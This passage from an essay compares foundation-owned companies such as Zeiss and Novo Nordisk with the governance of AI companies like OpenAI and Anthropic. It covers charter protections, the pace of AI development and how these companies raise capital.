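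OpenAI's nonprofit looks more like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, since it too controls the board with a minority of the shares. But its control has weaker legal protection. Zeiss's statute forbids its foundation to sell its shares, and a Danish foundation needs public authorities' approval to change its charter. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could vote to give up control unless a court stopped them.

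A precise charter is easier to defend than a broad one. Abbe wrote rules on hours and holidays that any worker could check, while Ben & Jerry's directors had to protect a "historical social mission" that might "evolve from time to time". An AI company's charter could guarantee its safety researchers a specific share of compute. That rule would need revising much sooner than Abbe's did, because what counts as safety research changes within a few years.

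The speed of AI development also limits the comparison. A foundation that takes a year to replace a failing board may do little harm to a lens maker, but in that year an AI company could train several models and allocate its compute four times. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards, and Brady's newsletter listed the announcement among the day's top leadership news.

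Foundation-owned companies also tend to grow from their own profits, because a foundation that wants to keep control cannot sell many voting shares and usually has no other money to invest. They can raise some money by selling part of a subsidiary. In 2016, for example, the chip equipment maker ASML paid foundation-owned Zeiss €1 billion for just under a quarter of its semiconductor business, but that was a tiny fraction of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. Special voting stock lets a company raise sums as large as Anthropic's without giving investors formal control, but investors without votes can still refuse to fund the next round. A loss-making AI company can't ignore that threat the way Novo Nordisk's foundation can while its company funds itself from profits.
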